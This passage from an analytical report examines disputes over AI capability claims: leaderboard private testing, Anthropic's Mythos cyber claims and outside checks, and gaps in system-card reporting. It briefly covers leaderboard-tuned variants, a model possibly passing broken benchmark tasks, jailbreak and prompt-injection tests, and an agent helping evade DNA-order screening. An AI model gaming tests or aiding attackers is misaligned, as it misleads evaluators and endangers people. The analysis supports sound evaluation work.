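The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated that 50 tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

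LMArena's criticism of the simulation is persuasive, but 11 points is half the spread among the four leading labs' top models in March 2026. New votes would eventually remove the effect of luck, though probably not before the launch-day headlines appeared. They wouldn't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really preferred, and LMArena thinks they shouldn't, because helping companies find their best model is part of what a good benchmark does.

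That defence works only if customers get the variant that won the votes. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary Maverick model did much worse when Meta submitted it.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the leaderboard's.

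LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. If so, access was fairer than the accusation implied. But even with equal access, readers would still see one score without knowing how many others there were. Willison was disappointed that LMArena didn't address this in its first replies, and thought the unpublished scores would be a valuable signal of how well companies build models.

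The accusation led to some changes. LMArena promised to say explicitly that every developer may test several variants, to mark retired models clearly, and to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. But the label applies only if a company has tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered it if they were all tested at the same time, but Google's 10 would not.

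Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further and permanently publish the score of every variant a company submits. LMArena kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. The researchers could count Meta's private variants by sampling votes on the site, but they never saw the variants' final scores, so they had to rely on simulations and on tests of Cohere's own models.

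## When a lab is accused of exaggerating danger: Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software for general release. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger. Most complaints about capability reports allege that a lab has made its product look better than it is, and rivals can often check such complaints by using the product. In this case, Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so most of the people who might have checked its claim couldn't.

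### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said on its launch page that Mythos Preview had taken a few weeks to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software's flaws before attackers had an equally strong model.

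The claim covers both finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit writing worried the company most.

Anthropic published these comparisons with its previous best model in the system card and in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026):

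| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147: turn known crashes into exploits | 181 working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| About 1,000 open-source projects: complete takeovers of a test program | 10 | 0 |

In the Firefox test, Mythos started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, and it worked without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Almost every success used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. The figure of 181 is therefore the number of successful attempts, not the number of separate ways into Firefox. Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card, but some readers missed these details. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for instance, wrote of "181 usable attacks" built from flaws that Mythos had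 found (Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*).

The system card also reports that an early version of the model, tested by outsiders, failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks in the areas its scaling policy covers, such as biological weapons, remained low. A footnote adds that the policy did not require the company to withhold the model, so outsiders had no published threshold to compare with its decision to do so.

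The evidence for "thousands" of flaws was thin at launch because over 99% of them were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had checked 198 of the model's bug reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. They admitted that withholding details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

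### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" but conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, so he was accusing Anthropic of exaggeration. He was also questioning its motive, which no test of the model could settle, because accurate warnings can also serve as marketing. Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor and had an obvious reason to play down a model that his customers couldn't buy from him. Anthropic doesn't always overstate the danger. METR later found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

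Critics with less at stake made more specific objections. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 zero-day flaws, so the ability wasn't new. He saw the 16-point gain on CyberGym as solid incremental progress. That is a fair description of the CyberGym result, and the gain may be even smaller, because Epoch AI later used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6. But the exploit tests show a much bigger jump.

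Newport also cited the same outside experiment twice, as if two groups had run it, and a reader corrected him in the comments. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. The erosion view predicts this discounting, which in this case applied to a safety warning.

### What the UK government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies that could test Mythos Preview. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, it succeeded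 73% of the time.

Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding independently confirms a serious ability, but it is much weaker than the claim in newspaper columns that any criminal could soon hack any major infrastructure.

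In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model appeared to have gained capabilities since launch. More likely, AISI's first test had used an early internal version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. The rise from three to six completions of the first simulation could also be luck, since a gap that large between two sets of ten attempts would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the partners' version was stronger.

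The two versions of Mythos caused a lot of confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well as Mythos on AISI's tests. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) took this as a reason to doubt that Mythos was special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the early version was close to GPT-5.5, and that several of the benchmarks people used were so easy that they couldn't separate the stronger version from GPT-5.5.

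Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, but the gap is clear on one of the harder tests, ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in a browser component. Mythos achieved the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester. Anthropic had supported ExploitBench's development, so the benchmark isn't wholly independent. Mythos also cost much more to run.

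### Could other models find the same flaws?

Several security companies tried to repeat Anthropic's showcase discoveries with publicly available models. Their results seem to conflict because the models got different amounts of help.

The most widely quoted attempt is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, who works for AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws. He isolated the code that contained each flaw and gave it to eight models, most of them small and cheap. All eight spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, even with a hint about where it was.

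A critic then asked whether the models could tell that the FreeBSD code was safe after its developers had fixed it. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18, a problem that a test using only flawed code can't reveal. In a project with 1,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model with those error rates would flag all ten plus about 660 harmless ones, so only 1.5% of its reports would be right. Ordinary code is probably less misleading than a freshly repaired flaw, so the true figure should be higher.

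| Who tested | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort (AISLE) | The relevant piece of code, with context or hints | FreeBSD: 8 of 8 models. OpenBSD: 1 of 8 in full |
| Vidoc Security | Code split into chunks, in a standard review workflow | FreeBSD: GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs each. OpenBSD: Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |
| Boberg (Semgrep) | The whole file and a plain request to find the flaw | Neither flaw found by any of five models |

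The penetration tester's essay summarises Boberg's results in *Needles and haystacks*. Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw in that experiment, but found it every time in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models*. The workflow around the model evidently mattered a great deal, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. All three teams also knew in advance which files held a flaw, whereas Anthropic's agents had to search whole projects, though their harness ranked the files first. Vidoc Security got only partial results on two other flaws.

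These experiments undermine the idea that only Mythos could recognize such flaws, but they don't show that a cheap model would have found them unaided. Some later evidence also counts against Mythos having a large lead in finding flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on one class of flaw. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws and Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 found 23.5%, and 80% of each model's reports were right. The testing company XBOW, however, concluded that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at finding flaws in websites when the source code was available.

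### What became of the flaws

If Anthropic had exaggerated the number of flaws, the developers who received the reports would find out. The first public reactions went both ways.

Mozilla said that Mythos had found 271 flaws in Firefox. The official advisory credited only three to Claude, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the rest were probably minor. Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla groups internally discovered bugs under a few public entries, which had made the total look small. It also made a dozen sample bug reports public early because of unusual public interest.

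Breaking into Firefox usually takes several flaws, and Mozilla doesn't build exploits to check whether a bug can be used, so its high rating doesn't mean that anyone could break in with the bug. Mozilla also greatly improved its own search software over the same period, so the increase wasn't due to the model alone.

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, says he was promised access to Mythos, waited for weeks and eventually got a report from someone else who had it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing".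 He also said that curl was only one codebase, and that the earlier tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in it.

Anthropic published fuller figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) on May 22. In its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these:

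- 1,587 were real (90.6%).
- 1,094 were real and deserved a high or critical rating (62.4%).

Among the real flaws, about 69% deserved the severe rating. The 89% agreement from April therefore looks optimistic, although the two samples may have differed. If the May rates held for the unchecked reports, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 severe flaws, enough to support the claim of "thousands" even though the model's own severity ratings were too high.

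Developers were harsher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after launch. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Adjusting the 6,202 reports for both false alarms and the maintainers' severity ratings would still leave roughly 3,000.

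Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of checked findings were real, because the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because the ledger held 2,736 entries and Anthropic had withdrawn about 9% of them, as its claim would predict. Most of the others were still waiting for an answer, so the withdrawn share could rise. A better complaint is that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202.

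In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was something "fishy" about how few flaws had been fixed, and that it was a big problem that Anthropic was asking for trust without details. The penetration tester's essay notes that Schneier advises AISLE. By May 22, developers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to dashboard text reproduced by Openwall (2026). But slow repair is poor evidence that the flaws were fake. Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, and Stenberg's account makes that believable. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them.

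### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

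OpenAI's rating partly vindicated Anthropic, which OpenAI's chief executive had mocked. It shows that OpenAI came to regard this kind of danger as real and limited access as a reasonable response. It also fits Anthropic's forecast in May that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos.

OpenAI's rating of Astra doesn't show that Mythos Preview had reached the same level in April. Astra is a different model, released five months later, and OpenAI used its own threshold and tests. AISI had not shown in April that Mythos could defeat well-protected systems. The rating also doesn't settle the argument about motives, because OpenAI now had the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to advertise a powerful model. OpenAI released Astra broadly, with stronger protections and some abilities held back, so its decision doesn't clearly support withholding a whole model.

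### Checking a model that few people can use

Outsiders can infer very little from Anthropic's refusal to give every sceptic a copy of Mythos. Sharing it that widely would have been reckless if Anthropic was right about the danger, but refusing would also have protected a false claim from exposure.

Anthropic could still disclose a good deal without helping attackers, and it eventually disclosed much of it:

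| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of flaws found, checked, rejected, reported and fixed | How many reports are real | Published on May 22 |
| Maintainers' severity ratings beside the model's | Whether the model overrates danger | Added to its ledger |
| Details after repair | Whether the showcase flaws were real | Promised within 135 days of reporting each flaw |
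| The same search by an older model on the same budget | Whether the gain came from the model or the spending | Did this on internal tests, not for the main discoveries |
| A confidential test by an outside body | Whether the ability is real | Gave AISI access |

In April, Anthropic published a *hash* of each document whose release it was delaying, and promised to release the documents later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, so once a document is released, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the document hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is serious or typical of the thousands of others.

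Anthropic sent its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the reviewed reports weren't a random sample. An outside body could have solved this problem by checking reports chosen at random. If it had checked 200 and found 90% of them real, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points. The public could have had that result in April without learning where any flaw was, though it would still have had to trust the outside body.

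The missing budget comparison matters most for the dispute about finding flaws. Epoch AI counted severe flaws recorded by 21 large organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and companies that spend far more on searching will find more flaws, even with an older model.

### Two ways to be wrong

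Believing a false alarm can do harm. Most developers go without a useful tool that about 50 favoured organisations can use. Overworked maintainers may have to drop other work to deal with a flood of overrated reports. Fort worried that the story of one indispensable secret model would discourage companies from using the AI tools already available to them. People who feel cheated will also be slower to believe the next warning.

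Dismissing a true alarm could do much more harm. If a lab had released such a model without safeguards, attackers could have used it against software that nobody had yet fixed, and the lab couldn't have undone the damage.

Restricting access to a model can be the right decision even when the model is unlikely to be dangerous. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as wrongly withholding a safe one, withholding is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Under those assumptions, a critic who is 80% sure that the danger is exaggerated should still support the restriction, but the company should not cite that support as agreement with its claims.

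Software developers could start checking their code with AI before the dispute was settled. Stenberg, who thought the hype was mostly marketing, still warned that projects that had never done this would probably find huge numbers of flaws, with Mythos or with many other models.

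## Do system cards give enough to check a claim?

A reader can check a claim in a system card by rerunning the test or by judging whether the published result supports the company's conclusion. An outsider needs the questions, the settings and access to the model to rerun a test, and a lab may have good reason to keep the questions in a bioweapons test private. Judging the conclusion requires only a few facts, such as the number of questions and how well people do on them. Labs could state most of these facts in a sentence each, but they often leave them out.

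### A rate without a sample size

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is over 70 pages long. Its chapter on hallucinations starts on page 19 and the next on page 20. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the card contained "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. OpenAI didn't address the missing number in the statement Forlini quotes.

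That number would help readers judge OpenAI's claim that noise and fixes explained the changes to its launch page, where Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Suppose OpenAI ran the test twice on separate samples of questions while the model's true rate stayed the same:

| Answers in each run | 95% margin of error around 4.2% | Probability of a gap this large by luck |
|---|---|---|
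| 100 | ±3.9 points | 37% |
| 475 | ±1.8 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | Practically zero |

Noise would be a good explanation for the gap with 100 answers but a poor one with 1,000, in which case OpenAI would need to identify a fix. If both runs used the same questions, their results would normally differ less by chance, so noise would be an even less likely explanation.

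OpenAI disclosed more about a biology test in its November card for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 19 percentage points, so a reader can see that the test can't distinguish between two models of similar ability. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

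### Nine facts about two tests

The next table shows whether two published accounts of risk tests include nine basic facts. The first account, in OpenAI's Astra card, describes a test of whether the model refuses a fixed set of "jailbreak" prompts, which attackers write to get round a model's refusals. The second, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions. SecureBio is an outside evaluator that specialises in biological risk. "Not stated" means the text describing the test doesn't include the fact.

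| Fact | Jailbreak test, OpenAI's card (September 3, 2026) | Virology test, SecureBio's post (December 2, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model version | Astra without its production safeguards | Four variants of one GPT-6.2 Astra model, with different safeguards |
| Harness | The model on its own, with no further detail | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated |
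| Number of runs | Not stated | At least 10 |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | Not stated |
| Human baseline | None, but earlier OpenAI models for comparison | 21.6% for experts |
| Pass mark set in advance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside testers | None named for this test | SecureBio |

SecureBio's post is a summary, and readers can't work out the margin of error from it alone. SecureBio's separate technical report covers methods and limitations, and includes a review of the work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

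OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it from the confidence intervals. If a score is p and its 95% margin of error is m, the number of prompts is roughly 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m². A score of 95% with a margin of two percentage points would imply about 456 prompts.

Another result in the same card doesn't allow this. OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page) rose from 96.23% for the older model to 99.79% for Astra, but the text doesn't give a margin of error or the number of attacks. The scores would fit a test of 477 attacks in which 18 succeeded against the older model and one against Astra. In that case, Astra's true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. If there were 100,000 attacks, it would almost certainly be between 0.18% and 0.24%. Readers can't tell which case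 applies from a score given to two decimal places.

SecureBio's detail about model versions mattered in another of its tests, which checked whether an agent would help someone evade the screening that companies do on orders for synthetic DNA. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology filters off refused only 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them with the filters still off. A result labelled just "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have come from either variant.

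SecureBio also explains that its virology score of about 61% leaves out questions the model refused. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 49 right, its score is 61% when refusals are left out and 49% when they count as wrong. The first figure is the better measure of what the model knows, but SecureBio warns readers that it doesn't measure how much help an ordinary user would get.

Anthropic used the same virology test in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days after publishing the card, it added a note acknowledging the contribution of CAIS, a nonprofit research group, to the evaluation. Both companies now give outside testers their own sections. OpenAI's Astra card has sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a METR report on the capabilities of Anthropic's newest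 model.

Two tests can't show which company reports best, and the other large labs vary too. When xAI launched Grok 4, it had no card to check for the nine facts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most popular models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can download. Cards from Google and Meta tended to contain more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. That is weak evidence of better reporting, because a card can mention many dangers without describing any tests. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often had only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no test method or observed failures.

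### How common the gaps are

The broadest measurement comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, who collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Anka Reuel and Hardy are both among the authors, so the people who criticised Astra's card also have a remedy to promote. They report that:

- Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.
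- On 180 combinations with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers supplied an average of 0.0% of the basic details needed to rerun the test, and outsiders supplied 16.6%.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, equivalent to three items out of 28.

In the 98.2% of cases where only one party reported a result, that party was usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tests where models act as agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Because so few results have a second source, readers can seldom compare one party's result with another's. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't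 account for the size of the test.

The second figure is damning, but it depends on which details count as basic. For most tests, these are the maximum length of the model's output and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. For agents, the basic details also include the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. Reasoning effort doesn't count as basic, although it can change a score far more than temperature does.

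The researchers' data collection may also favour outsiders. Many results came through testing software that can record settings automatically, while a developer might put those settings in a footnote that never reached the database. Even with this possible advantage, the outsiders left out five of every six details.

Academic researchers also leave out settings, though they have no model to sell. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the test. This supports the measurement view's claim that people omit settings for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't explain why developers do worse at this than outsiders on the same models and benchmarks.

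Disclosure may also be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases. The transparency index rates how open AI companies are about much more than test results, including training data, so it doesn't directly measure system cards. The average can also fall because secretive companies are added or the questions get harder. Only a comparison of the same companies on the same questions would show whether labs had become more secretive.

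### A template for biology tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. The authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a lab should report |
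|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Eliciting the model's ability | 3 | The exact model version and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the margin of error |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did, or why there is no human comparison |
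| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would change the conclusion, and any notable disagreements about it |

A reviewer gives one point for a criterion the report meets, half a point for one it partly meets, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, so a model-graded test with a human baseline has to meet 23 of the 28. Only facts in the report itself count, so a lab gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

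OpenAI already does part of what the first group asks. Its GPT-6.2 card labels some biology tests "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results OpenAI relied on.

A shortened STREAM entry for an imaginary model might look like this. The 48 questions and the 60% mark come from separate examples that McCaslin and colleagues give, and most of the other details are invented:

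| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the model could give a novice expert help with laboratory problems |
| Rule set in advance | A score below 60% is strong evidence that the ability is absent. At 60% or above, we will test further. |
| Questions | 48 multiple-choice questions, all used |
| Model | Release version with safeguards off, at high reasoning effort |
| Result | Mean of 57% over ten runs, with a range of 54% to 59% |
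| Human baseline | 60% for 30 science undergraduates with web access |
| Conclusion | The ability is absent |

The lab followed its own rule, and all ten runs came in below 60%. But with only 48 questions, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points. Repeating the test ten times evens out luck in the model's answers, but not in the choice of questions. On a larger set of similar questions, the model might score from 43% to 71%. For that whole range to fall below 60%, the model would have to score about 46% or less on the 48-question test.

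A reader can raise this objection only because the entry gives the number of questions. But the lab wouldn't lose many points for the weak conclusion, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only reporting. They accept that a report could meet the standard even if the tests and the risk assessment were badly flawed.

### Cards that software fills in

Evaluation Cards uses software to collect published results, so labs don't have to fill in a new form. The software works out when two names refer to the same model, flags what is missing, and traces each score to a particular test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 gets 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to a score Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark.

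For each result, the software shows whether anyone has supplied the basic settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who published the score, and whether it conflicts with other reports. One view gives researchers the details, and another explains them in plain language for officials. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, so labs have no reason to submit empty answers to raise a score. But if a lab leaves everything blank, the only consequence is that readers may notice.

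Following STREAM or Evaluation Cards doesn't fix a flawed benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. By then the top score on those tasks had risen to 80.3%. The sound tasks could account for at most 70 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have memorised the expected answers, or the tests might have accepted wrong ones. Even a perfect description of the harness and the number of runs wouldn't have shown readers that the tasks were broken.

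Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an "audit trail". It would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose and how much the answers may have leaked into training data. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the lab would publish a second score for that part. OpenAI published the overall result of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't use the audit to recalculate old scores.

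Ganhotra would apply the same rule to labs' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but did not describe the benchmark's contents or how it had vetted them.

### A public log of changed scores

Labs sometimes correct a card after publishing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep dated logs of their changes. Some entries are precise. In April 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview, because an older model had written it. It also renamed its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public one.

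Other entries record a change but not its size. OpenAI's September note about health scores cites a misconfiguration but gives neither the old nor the new scores. In another entry, OpenAI says it removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion, so later readers of the card cannot judge the plot for themselves.

A log is more necessary because OpenAI sometimes updates its older models and its tests. It warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may differ from those published at launch, and that scores from previous cards are generally not comparable. Someone who compares scores across three years of cards could therefore mistake changes in the tests for progress.

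Vincent Sunn Chen has suggested that companies explain each revised score, which they could do in a log. An entry might read: "On October 3, we lowered the coding score from 71.2% to 69.8% because the grader had wrongly accepted four answers. We regraded the rival models too, and their scores fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points."

Over time, a log would also show whether a lab's corrections tend to raise its own models' scores. If corrections were equally likely to raise or lower scores, at least 16 out of 20 would raise them only about 0.6% of the time. A lopsided record wouldn't prove bad faith, because software faults tend to make models fail tasks, and fixing them raises the score. But outsiders would know to look for mistakes that had inflated the lab's scores, since the lab had less reason to find those.

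### Hazards, secrets and cost

The most serious objection to fuller reporting is that it could help someone build a weapon. A sample question might name a dangerous pathogen, and a detailed result might show attackers which steps a model can help with. STREAM allows a lab to withhold such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. In one example, the lab blacks out the pathogen and the procedure but leaves enough of the question to show how hard it is. Most of the nine facts in the earlier table carry much less risk. An attacker probably couldn't use the number of questions or the margin of error, for example.

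Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. A lab may have spent months developing the prompts and tools that get the best results from its model, and a full description would help its competitors. It may also need to keep a benchmark's questions private. Neither reason applies to the number of runs, or to whether the lab used its own harness for one model and a standard harness for another.

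Meeting the reporting criteria would take more work than it first appears. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, but a card with ten biology tests might have to meet 18 criteria for each test, plus five for the card as a whole. At two sentences per criterion, staff would have to write about 370 sentences, or perhaps 7,000 words, just before a launch. They could reuse some of this text in the next card, and outside testers could write up their own tests. Reuel and colleagues point out that documentation people must fill in by hand has historically had little uptake, so they had software collect the information instead. Longer cards also take more time to read.

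### The tests that never reach the card

Templates can expose some kinds of selective reporting. A lab can't easily pass off its best run as typical if it reports the mean, the maximum and the number of runs. Stating how many of a benchmark's questions it used, and how it chose them, also prevents it from quietly dropping the hard ones.

But STREAM applies only to the tests a lab decides to report, so a lab could get full marks on every entry while leaving out the most alarming test. Evaluation Cards can't detect the missing test either, because its software collects only published information. Better forms could even do harm here by making an incomplete card look thorough.

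Medicine had the same problem, and since 1996 researchers have had the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a model for AI, but they note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. A reporting standard can improve published trials without revealing data that a company wants to hide.

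A lab could make omissions visible by giving an outside body a list of its planned tests before it has any results, and later accounting for every test on the list. The lab could still run tests privately first and leave those with unwelcome results off the list, so the outside body would also need to check what the lab had already run. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

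## What can outside evaluators settle?

An outside evaluator can catch a missing test or a misleading summary only if the lab gives it access. How far its findings settle an argument depends on what it is allowed to see and publish, who pays for the work and how precise the result is. METR has left the fullest record because it usually publishes the terms of its work along with its findings.

### One test, three answers

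In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a month before the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

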